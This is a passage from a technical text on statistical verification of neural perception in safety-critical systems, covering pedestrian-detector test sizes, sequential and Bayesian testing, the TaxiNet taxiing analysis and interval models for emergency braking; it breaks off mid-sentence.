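The smallest fixed-size test that can support the claim is one in which the detector misses nobody. A detector with miss rate p gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want this to be at most α, say 5%, for a detector at the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

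n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so at 95% confidence n is about 3/p. The detector needs 2,995 encounters in a row without a miss. At 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3 and the test takes about 4,600 encounters.

If the plan allows for one miss, the test has to be long enough that a detector at the limit would have at most one miss only 5% of the time. With m = np as the expected number of misses, the condition is approximately

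e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

which gives m = 4.7. For two misses the bracket becomes 1 + m + m²/2, and m is 6.3. The last column of the table assumes that a test fleet records 1,000 pedestrian encounters a day.

| Miss-rate limit p | Encounters with no miss | With one miss | With two misses | Days or years without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 | 30 days |
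| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million | 82 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 470 million | 630 million | 820 years |

A test that permits no misses often fails good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 5×10⁻⁴, half the limit, completes 2,995 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. Even a detector with a miss rate one tenth of the limit fails about one test in four. Allowing up to two misses in 6,300 encounters gives the same protection against bad detectors and fails that second detector only 2.6% of the time.

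SMIRK, the simulated braking system with a 7% limit on misses, needs relatively few samples. At 99% confidence, 64 independent encounters without a miss would be enough to support the claim that it meets the limit. But a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians would pass such a test less than 4% of the time, so SMIRK's developers would do better to run a longer test that permits some misses.

### Deciding after each encounter

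A plan with a fixed number of encounters can waste effort. If the detector misses five pedestrians in the first 200 encounters, there is little reason to run the other 6,100. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) evaluates the evidence after every encounter and stops when the evidence is strong enough to conclude either that the detector meets the miss-rate limit or that it doesn't. Younes and Simmons introduced the SPRT into statistical model checking.

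The testers first choose two miss rates to tell apart: a good rate p₀ = 10⁻⁴, at which the detector should pass, and a bad rate p₁ = 10⁻³, at which it should fail. After n encounters with k misses, they calculate how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good one:

ratio = [ p₁^k × (1 − p₁)^(n−k) ] / [ p₀^k × (1 − p₀)^(n−k) ]

A high ratio is evidence of a bad detector. If both error probabilities are to be 5%, Wald's thresholds are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and its inverse, 1/19. The testers reject the detector when the ratio reaches 19, accept it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise continue. (The overview by Legay and Delahaye prints these two verdicts the wrong way round.)

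Logarithms turn the calculation into a running score. It starts at 0, and the thresholds are +2.944 and −2.944. An encounter without a miss changes the score by

ln( 0.999 / 0.9999 ) = −0.0009005

and a miss adds ln(10) = 2.303. With no misses, the score reaches −2.944 after 2.944/0.0009005, or about 3,270 encounters. It takes about 2,560 further encounters to make up for each miss. A single miss can never cause rejection, because 2.303 is below the upper threshold, but two misses close together can.

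| Misses so far | Accept after this many encounters | Reject if the latest miss comes within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,270 | – |
| 1 | 5,830 | – |
| 2 | 8,390 | 1,850 |
| 3 | 10,940 | 4,400 |

For a detector with the good rate, the sequential test takes about 4,200 encounters on average, and the detector passes at the first opportunity 72% of the time. The fixed plan for the same pair of rates takes 6,300 encounters. The sequential test has no maximum length, though it ends with probability 1.

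Wald's thresholds are approximations, so the actual error probabilities can differ slightly from the chosen ones. In this example, neither can exceed 5.3%. Legay and Delahaye cite a case from Younes's thesis in which the chosen error probabilities were 20% and 10%. The theoretical upper bounds were 22.2% and 12.5%, but the error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were only 17.5% and 8.2%.

Miss rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ form the indifference region. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2,000 lies inside it and passes somewhat more than a third of the time, although it meets the limit. To enforce the limit, testers must set the bad rate equal to it. If they centred the region on 10⁻³, a detector that exceeded the limit could pass far more often than 5% of the time.

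Developers whose detector is only twice as good as the limit will want a narrower region, which makes the test longer. With a good rate of 5×10⁻⁴, an encounter without a miss moves the score by only 0.0005, so acceptance takes at least 5,890 encounters. Misses also occur about every 2,000 encounters, and each one adds another 1,390 to the number needed. The average test length rises to roughly 17,000 encounters. The number of samples generally grows with the inverse square of the region's width, according to *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* (2014).

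### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistical model checking gives the probability that the miss rate is below the limit, given the test results and what the testers believed beforehand. That earlier belief, the prior, is a probability distribution over all possible miss rates. After each encounter, Bayes' theorem gives more weight to the miss rates that make the observed result more likely. The update is easy when the prior is a beta distribution. If the prior is Beta(a, b), then after k misses in n encounters the updated belief, the posterior, is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act much like counts of misses and detections observed before the test.

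In 2013 Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke applied the method to a simulated fuel control system with built-in fault tolerance, and they reported faster verification than with other statistical techniques. How much testing it takes depends on the prior. For the pedestrian detector, with no misses observed, four priors give these results:

| Prior belief about the miss rate | Encounters without a miss before the limit is 95% probable |
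|---|---|
| Uniform: every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys prior, which favours rates near 0 and 1 | about 1,920 |
| Beta(1, 999), with an average of one in 1,000 | 1,996 |
| Beta(1, 9999), with an average of one in 10,000 | 0 |

The uniform prior requires almost exactly as many samples as the zero-miss rule. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use to express a lack of information, requires more than a third fewer. With the last prior, the testers are 99.995% sure that the detector meets the miss-rate limit before they run it.

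A prior can also represent doubt. Suppose the testers think that the detector's miss rate is either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻³, with equal probability. The posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio in Wald's SPRT, which is the Bayesian test for this particular prior, as *Statistical Model Checking for Biological Applications* points out. The odds reach 19 to 1 in favour of the lower rate after 3,270 encounters without a miss. Testers who initially gave the lower rate only a 10% chance would need 5,710.

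So a Bayesian result is incomplete without its prior and the reasons for choosing that prior. The prior might be based on tests of an earlier version of the detector, or of the same version in another city, and a critic can ask how similar the versions or cities are. Conservative Bayesian inference, discussed later with unrepresentative test data, requires specifying only a few features of the prior and assumes the worst about the rest.

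### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Engineers working on aircraft software faced limits like those in the lower rows of the zero-miss table long before neural networks arrived. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

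In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system has a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. If a test that ends at the first failure wrongly rejects a good system 5% of the time, it also accepts a system ten times worse about half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but increases the average duration of the test with 10,000 copies to 342 years.

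Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing, which helps a system that receives few inputs. If one input arrives per day and a computer can test it in a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.32 years. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs per second, so it gains almost nothing. A pedestrian detector lies in between, since a computer may replay in one second an encounter that took ten minutes of driving to find. But replaying the same recording adds no information about other pedestrians, so testers still have to collect new encounters and confirm that a pedestrian was present in each one.

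The next approach was to test a program and repair its bugs. In one experiment, programmers removed six bugs in turn, and the program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008, against a target of 2.8×10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, they would have to find 23 bugs, and the last would take 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. The total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. Large faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli rejected a third approach, which was to run several separately written programs and take a vote, because no feasible amount of testing can show that the programs fail independently. Redundant detectors on freight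 trains have the same problem.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the limit from the Bayesian side. For an observer who starts in complete ignorance and has seen a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will survive a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this is one half, so a thousand failure-free hours give even odds of another thousand. Even odds of 10⁹ failure-free hours therefore require observing 10⁹ failure-free hours first. A strong prior would reduce the observation needed, but the prior must itself be supported by evidence. If a development team has produced ten systems and all of them met their targets, the probability that the eleventh will too is only 11/12, starting from ignorance. An engineer may be able to argue that a simple conventional program contains no faults, but Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument can work for learned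 models.

The best-known calculation for cars is a direct use of the 3/p rule. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 1.09×10⁻⁸ per mile:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09×10⁻⁸) ≈ 3.0 / (1.09×10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

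All 275 million miles must be free of fatalities. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and if two occur, to about 580 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in 12.5 years. A fleet of 10,000 would take about 46 days, so putting that many unproven cars on the road is a bigger obstacle than the time. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, instead of just bounding it, requires enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles.

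The distances are much shorter for more common events. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it does no worse by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Accepting lower confidence also shortens the distance. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time.

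The practical limit therefore depends on the system and the budget. Littlewood and Strigini returned to their paper twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had meant to show how much failure-free operation each claim needs, so that readers could judge whether that much testing was feasible. Faster computers had since made much longer tests possible. But in a very long test, doubts about the test equipment and the rule for deciding whether an answer is correct can outweigh the statistical uncertainty.

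For a pedestrian detector, that rule usually depends on human annotation. Suppose annotators overlook one pedestrian in 10,000, and the detector misses the same dark, half-hidden figures. Those encounters never enter the count, so the test could show no misses in a million encounters for a detector that misses 10⁻⁴ of all pedestrians. A simulator avoids this problem because it records the position of every pedestrian, and rare-event methods can reduce the number of runs (see the later case on driving simulators). The testers must then show that the simulated pedestrians are realistic.

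### Stopping at a convenient moment

The table for the zero-miss rule assumes that the testers choose one row and one column before they start. Suppose they plan for 3,000 encounters without a miss, but the detector misses one. They extend the test to 4,700 encounters, where the table allows one miss. If a second miss occurs, they extend it again to 6,300.

Each of these plans has a 5% chance of passing a detector whose miss rate is exactly at the limit. If the testers use the plans one after another, such a detector passes at the first check with probability 5.0%, at the second with 2.6% and at the third with 1.8%, or 9.4% in total. The testers report 95% confidence, but their procedure provides less than 91%. If they kept extending the test indefinitely, the detector would eventually pass with probability 1.

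Some tools make the same mistake automatically by recalculating a confidence interval after every run and stopping when it is narrow enough. When misses are rare, each miss widens the interval and each run without one narrows it, so these tools tend to stop during a stretch with unusually few misses. Budde and colleagues show that stopping this way invalidates the guarantee even for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is valid when the number of runs is fixed. Of the ten tools they surveyed that let the user specify a margin, only two defaulted to a method with a proven guarantee.

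Wald's test permits a check after every encounter because its thresholds allow for all the checks. Another way to allow for repeated checks is to divide the error allowance among them. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) does this for an unknown number of checks by giving each one a fixed share of the remaining allowance. With a share of one half, the first check may use 2.5%, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%, and the total never exceeds 5%. For the pedestrian detector, the first check, which allows no misses, then comes after 3,690 encounters instead of 3,000. The second, which allows one miss, comes after about 6,380 instead of 4,700.

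A Bayesian posterior does not depend on why the testers stopped, which advocates of the method count as an advantage. However, it does not guarantee a fixed limit on how often bad detectors pass. With a uniform prior, testers who stop when the posterior probability that the detector meets the limit reaches 95% stop at almost exactly the numbers in the zero-miss table, so a detector at the limit again passes 9.4% of the time within the first three checks. The 95% is correct only as an average over detectors whose miss rates follow the prior.

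### Retraining after a miss

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian with an umbrella in encounter 2,100. The developers add images of umbrellas to the training data, retrain the network and run it on the same 3,000 encounters, and it detects every pedestrian.

The second result does not support the claim that the miss rate is below 10⁻³. The formula (1 − p)ⁿ gives the probability that a detector with miss rate p passes n encounters by luck, provided those encounters played no part in producing it. The new detector was changed in response to encounter 2,100, so its success there was expected. In the extreme case, a network could memorise all 3,000 test encounters and still miss 2% of pedestrians elsewhere.

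The 2,099 successes before the miss cannot be counted either, because they came from the old network. Retraining can change the network's response to any image, including images unrelated to umbrellas. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem for repairs to ordinary programs. A repair can introduce a new fault, there is no limit to the harm it may do, and they saw no way to gain confidence in it except to run the program again for a long time without failure. The retrained detector must therefore be tested on about 3,000 new encounters.

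Testing each version on fresh encounters avoids the problem of reuse, but the risk of wrongly passing at least one version still grows with the number tested. If the developers produce 20 versions, all with a miss rate exactly at the limit, and test each on its own 3,000 encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep the total risk at 5%, they can limit the risk for each version to 0.25%. This is the Bonferroni correction, which D'Argenio and colleagues use when evaluating many strategies at once. The factor in the zero-miss rule then rises from 3.0 to 6.0, so each version needs about 6,000 encounters without a miss.

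The correction does not require the 20 tests to be independent, so an outside tester can reuse one secret set of 6,000 encounters for all of them. The tester tells the developers only whether each version has passed, and stops at the first pass or after 20 attempts. Until then every answer is "fail", which reveals nothing about the individual encounters, so later versions cannot adapt to them. The guarantee still holds, but the developers do not learn which cases the detector missed, such as a person with an umbrella. If the tester shows them an image of a missed case, the next version needs a new test set.

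## An aircraft steering by camera: from measured errors to the chance of leaving the taxiway

Testers can assess a pedestrian detector one encounter at a time, because a miss in one does not affect the next. An aircraft that steers by camera is harder to assess. If its network estimates the heading wrongly, the aircraft turns, and the camera takes the next image from a worse position. Error rates measured on single images therefore do not directly give the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

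In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated the chance of leaving the taxiway for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a colour image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its heading relative to the line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. On 11,108 images supplied by Boeing, the average errors were about 1.2 m in distance and 7.9° in heading. Boeing also required that the aircraft never stray more than 8 m from the line and never turn more than 35° away from it. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls TaxiNet a foundational baseline, although TaxiNet cannot tell where on the airport the aircraft is.

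### Replacing the camera with a table

Nobody has an equation for the images a camera will record in every light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table that gives the probability of each possible reading for each true position of the aircraft. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) had already used confusion matrices in this way, but without confidence intervals.

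The table needs a finite number of positions. Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into three classes: straight (within about 11.7° of the line), left and right. That makes 15 combinations. They then counted how TaxiNet classified the heading in the 11,108 images:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
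|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total turns the matrix into transition probabilities. For an aircraft that points straight ahead:

4748 / 7035 = 0.675 (read as straight)
2139 / 7035 = 0.304 (read as left)
148 / 7035 = 0.021 (read as right)

The same division gives 0.043, 0.957 and 0 for the second row and 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516 for the third. TaxiNet classifies the heading correctly in 70% of the images, but it classifies a straight heading as left 14 times as often as right, so the controller will tend to steer too far right. A second matrix covers the five strips. The size of these matrices depends only on the number of classes, so a network with a billion parameters would not need a larger model.

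### The loop as a Markov chain

At each step, the model draws a position reading and a heading reading from the rows for the aircraft's true state. The controller treats these readings as correct and chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft then makes that move. From a straight heading, one right turn leaves it pointing right and one strip further to the right, and a second takes it past the 35° limit.

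The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore a sum over all pairs of readings that lead to a command with that result:

P(s → s′) = sum of P(position reading | true position) × P(heading reading | true heading)

The next state depends only on the current one, so the whole loop is a Markov chain. The two requirements become PCTL queries, with cte for the distance from the centre line and he for the heading:

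P=? [ F ( |cte| > 8 m ) ]
P=? [ F ( |he| > 35° ) ]

A P=? query returns the probability itself instead of comparing it with a threshold. Without a time limit, the result would be of little use for judging safety, because a chain that can fail from every state is certain to fail eventually. The model therefore counts its steps and stops at a chosen horizon.

### Two steps by hand

The aircraft starts centred and straight, so the correct command is to go straight. It turns right by mistake mainly when the network misreads the heading as left, and the probability of that misreading is 0.304. If the network also places the aircraft too far right, the errors cancel and the controller goes straight. With the probabilities from the position table included, the chance of a wrong right turn is about 0.27.

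The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right, and it should turn left. It turns right again if, for example, the network reads the heading as left (probability 0.107) and also reads the position as centred. The chance of a second wrong right turn is about 0.037. The probability of breaking the heading limit in two actions is then

0.27 × 0.037 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Two wrong left turns add almost nothing, because the network rarely reads a heading as right when it isn't.

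Ten actions with three possible commands each give 59,049 sequences, too many to follow by hand. PRISM, the model checker used in the study, does not need to list them. It can keep one probability for each state and update all of them after every action:

new probability of s′ = sum over all s of (old probability of s) × P(s → s′)

Probability that enters a failure state stays there, so the failure probability at any horizon is the amount collected so far. The work per action stays the same however long the run is. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an extended version of the study, includes the model's code. Iterating it gives these results:

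| Actions | Heading limit broken | Aircraft off the taxiway |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.9% |

The unit of exposure here is an action, which has no set duration in the model. At 5 m/s and a heading of 35°, an aircraft drifts 2.9 m sideways in a second, so it needs at least a second to move over by one strip. Ten actions might then represent 10 to 20 seconds of taxiing. An 8% chance of leaving the taxiway in that time rules out unsupervised use, but the requirement cannot be expressed per taxi operation until someone ties the model's steps to real time.

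### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, which checks for images the network is likely to misread. The guard uses logical rules, extracted from the network, that link certain patterns of internal neuron values to wrong answers. If an image fails the check, the system takes another. After a set number of consecutive failures, it stops the aircraft or switches to another safe mode.

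Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. In the model, each new image passes with probability 0.821, and the readings come from new confusion matrices built only from images that passed. With the guard, the chance of breaking the heading limit within two actions falls from 0.98% to 0.43%.

The drawback is that the aircraft sometimes stops. If the system allows three attempts and the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.179³, or 0.6%. But successive images are not independent. In the extreme case, the attempts all pass or all fail together, and the system stops at 17.9% of readings however many attempts it allows. The model also uses one pass rate for all states. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate rate for each state would be more precise. This would matter if the guard rejected more images when the aircraft was already pointing the wrong way.

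### From uncertain tables to an uncertain result

The table entries are estimates. The 0.107 in the two-step calculation comes from 211 of 1,972 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.094 to 0.121. To carry such uncertainty through to the final result, the study used a tool called FACT, which implements formal verification with confidence intervals. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (2021) describes the method. The method calculates an interval for each unknown transition probability from the observed counts, and derives an algebraic formula for the property of interest with those probabilities as variables. It then uses the formula and the intervals to bound the property.

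All the intervals must be correct together, so each needs a higher confidence level than the final result. The TaxiNet model has eight rows, three for heading and five for position. If the rows are statistically independent, 95% confidence overall requires 0.95^(1/8), or 99.4%, for each row. The interval around 0.107 then widens from ±0.014 to ±0.019.

The size of the formula limits how long a run FACT can analyze. Each further action multiplies in more table entries, so the number of terms grows quickly. Within two hours, FACT did not get past a horizon of four steps, which allows only three actions because the counter in the code starts at 1. PRISM can easily calculate failure probabilities for much longer runs, but these are point estimates with no stated confidence. Interval MDPs, which the emergency-braking case uses, keep the probability ranges inside the model and avoid the large formula.

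### What the tables leave out

The study assumes that all images come from one fixed distribution and that the test images are independent samples from it. A change in lighting alone can break the first assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports separate TaxiNet matrices for bright and dark images. When the aircraft was centred and straight, the network classified 964 bright images correctly and 44 as centred but pointing left. In the dark set, it classified 499 correctly and 621 as centred but pointing left. A single matrix averages such conditions, so the resulting 0.304 may be far too high on a clear day and too low at dusk. The case on driving simulators discusses separate models for different conditions.

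Average error rates can also hide the effect of particular conditions. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran a Boeing taxiing system in the flight simulator X-Plane and searched automatically for conditions that made it fail. In some, the aircraft left the runway entirely. Retraining removed several of the failures. A confusion matrix measured before the search would have covered the failure conditions only if the test set happened to include them.

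The independence of the images is also doubtful, because test images for taxiing systems usually come in sequences from simulated runs. If the 1,972 images of right-pointing aircraft contained only as much information as 197 independent ones, the 95% interval around 0.107 would be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.06 to 0.15. The chain also assumes that each reading is drawn independently of earlier ones. The emergency-braking case covers errors that persist from frame to frame.

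To keep the model simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues also treated the position and heading readings as independent. The second wrong turn in the hand calculation happens only when both readings are wrong at once. If the errors always occurred together, the probability of that turn could rise from 0.037 to about 0.107, and the two-step failure probability from 1% to 2.9%. If they never occurred together, both probabilities would be close to zero.

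The results on bright images suggest that position and heading errors tend to occur together. The network misread the heading in 7% of cases when it correctly read the aircraft as centred, but in 48% when it wrongly read an aircraft one strip off centre as centred. The scenario-based study avoids the problem by counting position and heading as a pair. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) likewise treats them as a pair, with a network that classifies the 15 combined states directly. Joint tables need more data because the same images must fill a 15-by-15 matrix.

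Some cells will then be empty, as one cell in the heading matrix already is. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left-pointing aircraft as pointing right, so the model sets the probability of this error to zero. But the data show only that the probability is below about 0.14% at 95% confidence, by the zero-miss rule from the pedestrian test.

Dropping a transition removes every route that passes through it. Suppose an aircraft can fail only through a transition with a true probability of 0.001 per action, and the test set contains no example of it. Over 1,000 actions the aircraft fails with probability 63%, but the model gives 0% for any number of actions. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* gives unobserved but possible transitions as the reason for using intervals instead of point estimates, so an analysis that drops these transitions first loses much of the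 benefit of intervals. A simple remedy is to add one to every count, which turns the zero into 1/2,104, or about 0.0005. This keeps the route in the model, though the value comes from the rule and not from any observed error.

### Working out what perception must deliver

The analysis so far starts from a particular network and calculates the risk. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, instead derived what any network would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. Their model keeps the controller and the aircraft's motion but allows any reading at any time. An algorithm works backwards from the failure states and rules out each reading that would lead to one. The remaining readings define the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the readings that still guarantees safety.

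This assumption tolerates harmless errors. In a version of the model with three strips, suppose that the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right. It must turn left, and the controller turns it left for three readings: "right of centre, pointing right", "right of centre, straight" and "centred, pointing right". According to the published tables, TaxiNet reads both position and heading correctly with probability 0.602 × 0.516, or 31%. It gives one of the three safe readings with probability 74%. A test that counted every misreading would record an error in 69% of such images, although only 26% endanger the aircraft. Boeing was using conditions of this kind to help work out requirements for the network.

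The result also depends strongly on how the taxiway is divided. The three-strip tables give a 6.4% chance of leaving the taxiway within two actions, while the five-strip model gives zero. An action moves the aircraft by one strip, however wide the strip is, so with three strips two actions are enough to go over the edge. Neither figure is reliable without a check against the aircraft's real motion.

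The weakest assumption can also run on board as a monitor that stops the aircraft before a dangerous command takes effect. The aircraft's true position is unknown, so the monitor uses only the network's readings. From a known starting point, it can track where the aircraft must be because, in the model, each reading determines the command and each command determines the movement. It needs one internal state for each reachable combination of position and heading, which is seven states with three strips and 301 with 101. PRISM confirmed that the model with the monitor never reaches a failure state.

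That guarantee requires the real aircraft to move exactly as modelled. Wind, wheel slip or an uneven surface would gradually make the tracked position wrong. If the motion were that predictable, the aircraft could taxi from a known starting point without a camera. The monitor also does not improve the network's accuracy. With the three-strip tables, it has a 7.7% chance of stopping the aircraft within two actions. Over longer runs the chance of a stop approaches 100%, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

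A requirement that forbids every unsafe reading may be too strict for any trained network. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called PACTI that allows occasional errors. Engineers specify a requirement for the whole system and a minimum probability of meeting it, and PACTI calculates how accurate perception must be, expressed as a confusion matrix. Engineers can then compare that matrix with the measured one.

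### Generating the images instead

Another approach keeps the perception network in the model and replaces only the camera. A second network, called a perception surrogate, generates the image that the camera would record from a given position. A verifier can then bound how the perception network responds to every image the surrogate can produce. Earlier surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose images vary with random numbers that have no physical meaning, so it is unclear which lighting or weather is covered by a proof over a range of those numbers.

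In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the surrogate has inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a permitted range. The method assigns no probabilities to these conditions, despite the word "stochastic" in the title. The proof must hold for every combination of conditions at every step, including when the same bad light lasts for a whole run, so it does not assume that frames are independent. The method also cannot take into account that a dangerous condition is rare, so a single one within the permitted range is enough for the system to fail verification.

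For taxiing, Akinwande and colleagues tested only the quality of the images. Their largest model, with 231,000 parameters, scored 0.904 for structural similarity to unseen simulator frames, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier GAN with 2.76 million parameters scored 0.855. The images are greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels.

They ran the verification on an emergency-braking system. They divided the starting states, with distances of up to 60 m and speeds of up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells. Using an existing greyscale GAN as the surrogate, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the failures provide little information about perception, because even full braking cannot stop the car in time from about 31% of the starting states. For colour images they used their own surrogate and proved 4,677 cells safe, but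 1,825 were still undecided after 550 hours of computation on graphics processors.

These proofs apply to the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely those images match simulator frames, but they have no formal guarantee linking the surrogate to the camera it replaces. They also have not yet trained a surrogate on data from a real camera.

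## Emergency braking with an object detector: intervals, and frames that are not independent

Whether emergency braking prevents a collision depends on how far away the obstacle is when the detector first finds it. A car at 20 m/s that can decelerate at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so it can stop in time if the first detection is at 30 m but not if it is at 20 m. The detection rate also depends on distance, because a distant car or pedestrian covers only a few pixels. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* uses a single confusion matrix, which averages over all distances and loses this information.

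### A confusion matrix for each distance

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, built a separate matrix for each 10 m of distance up to 100 m. They ran the object detector YOLOv3 on front-camera images from 85 scenes of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and took the distances from a laser scanner on the car. Each scene lasts 20 seconds and has 40 labelled frames. Within 10 m, the detector found 31 pedestrians and missed 121, a detection rate of 20%.

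The matrices supplied the transition probabilities of a Markov chain, as in the taxiing study. The modelled car must stop just before a crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. It met these requirements with a probability of only about 20%. At low speeds, using a separate matrix for each distance roughly doubled the probability compared with a single matrix. Badithela and colleagues attributed the poor results to the detector, which was trained on a different image collection, used one camera and did not track objects between frames. When they tried random matrices in which the detector found more than 99% of pedestrians, the probability was close to 100%.

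They also counted a miss only when the detector reported no pedestrian in a frame that contained at least one, because a car that has to stop for a group of pedestrians needs to detect only one of them. YOLOv3 reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 frames (27%) with at least one pedestrian within 10 m, compared with 20% of individual pedestrians. Counting by frame also removes the assumption that objects in the same frame are detected independently. With a matrix for individuals, the model makes that assumption when it multiplies the detection probabilities of all objects in a frame, even though one truck can hide several pedestrians.

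All these rates are point estimates. If the 152 sightings within 10 m were independent, the 95% interval around the 20% would run from about 14% to 28%. But at two frames per second, a pedestrian who stands near the car for five seconds accounts for ten sightings, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### An interval for every distance

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replaced the point estimates with intervals. Their car approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay more than 5 m away from it:

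G ( d > 5 )

When the detector reports the obstacle in a frame, the controller calculates the time to collision and a warning index, which compares the distance to the obstacle with the braking distance. It brakes fully if both values are at or below their thresholds, lightly if only one is, and not at all if neither is. If the detector misses the obstacle, the controller does not brake, even if it was braking a moment earlier.

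To build the perception model, Cleaveland and colleagues divide the distance to the obstacle into bins. For each bin they calculate the share of frames with a detection and its exact Clopper-Pearson interval, as in the earlier pedestrian test. They divide the permitted error evenly among the bins, which by Boole's inequality keeps the total error within the limit. With 42 bins of 5 m and a permitted error of 5%, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/42, or 99.88%.

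These intervals apply to the average detection rate in a bin, which may differ from the rate at a particular distance. In one test, Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the detector with a weighted coin whose probability of detection at distance d was

p(d) = 1 / ( 1 + e^(0.1 × (d − 35)) )

In a bin from 30 to 40 m, this probability falls from 62% to 38%, and the average is 50%. With enough data the interval shrinks to a narrow band around 50%, which excludes the true rate at both ends of the bin. The last step therefore widens each interval. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve, which has the same S-shape as p(d), to all the frames. Within each bin they take the difference δ between the curve's highest and lowest values, and extend the interval by δ at both ends:

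[ low − δ, high + δ ]

The result is an interval MDP, in which the probability of a detection can take any value in the range for the current bin. A second model describes the controller and the car's motion. It divides the car's possible positions and speeds into cells, and leaves open which cell comes next if a step could end in more than one. PRISM works backwards from the states in which the car has stopped or crashed. For a state s whose detection probability lies between l and u, the highest risk of a collision is

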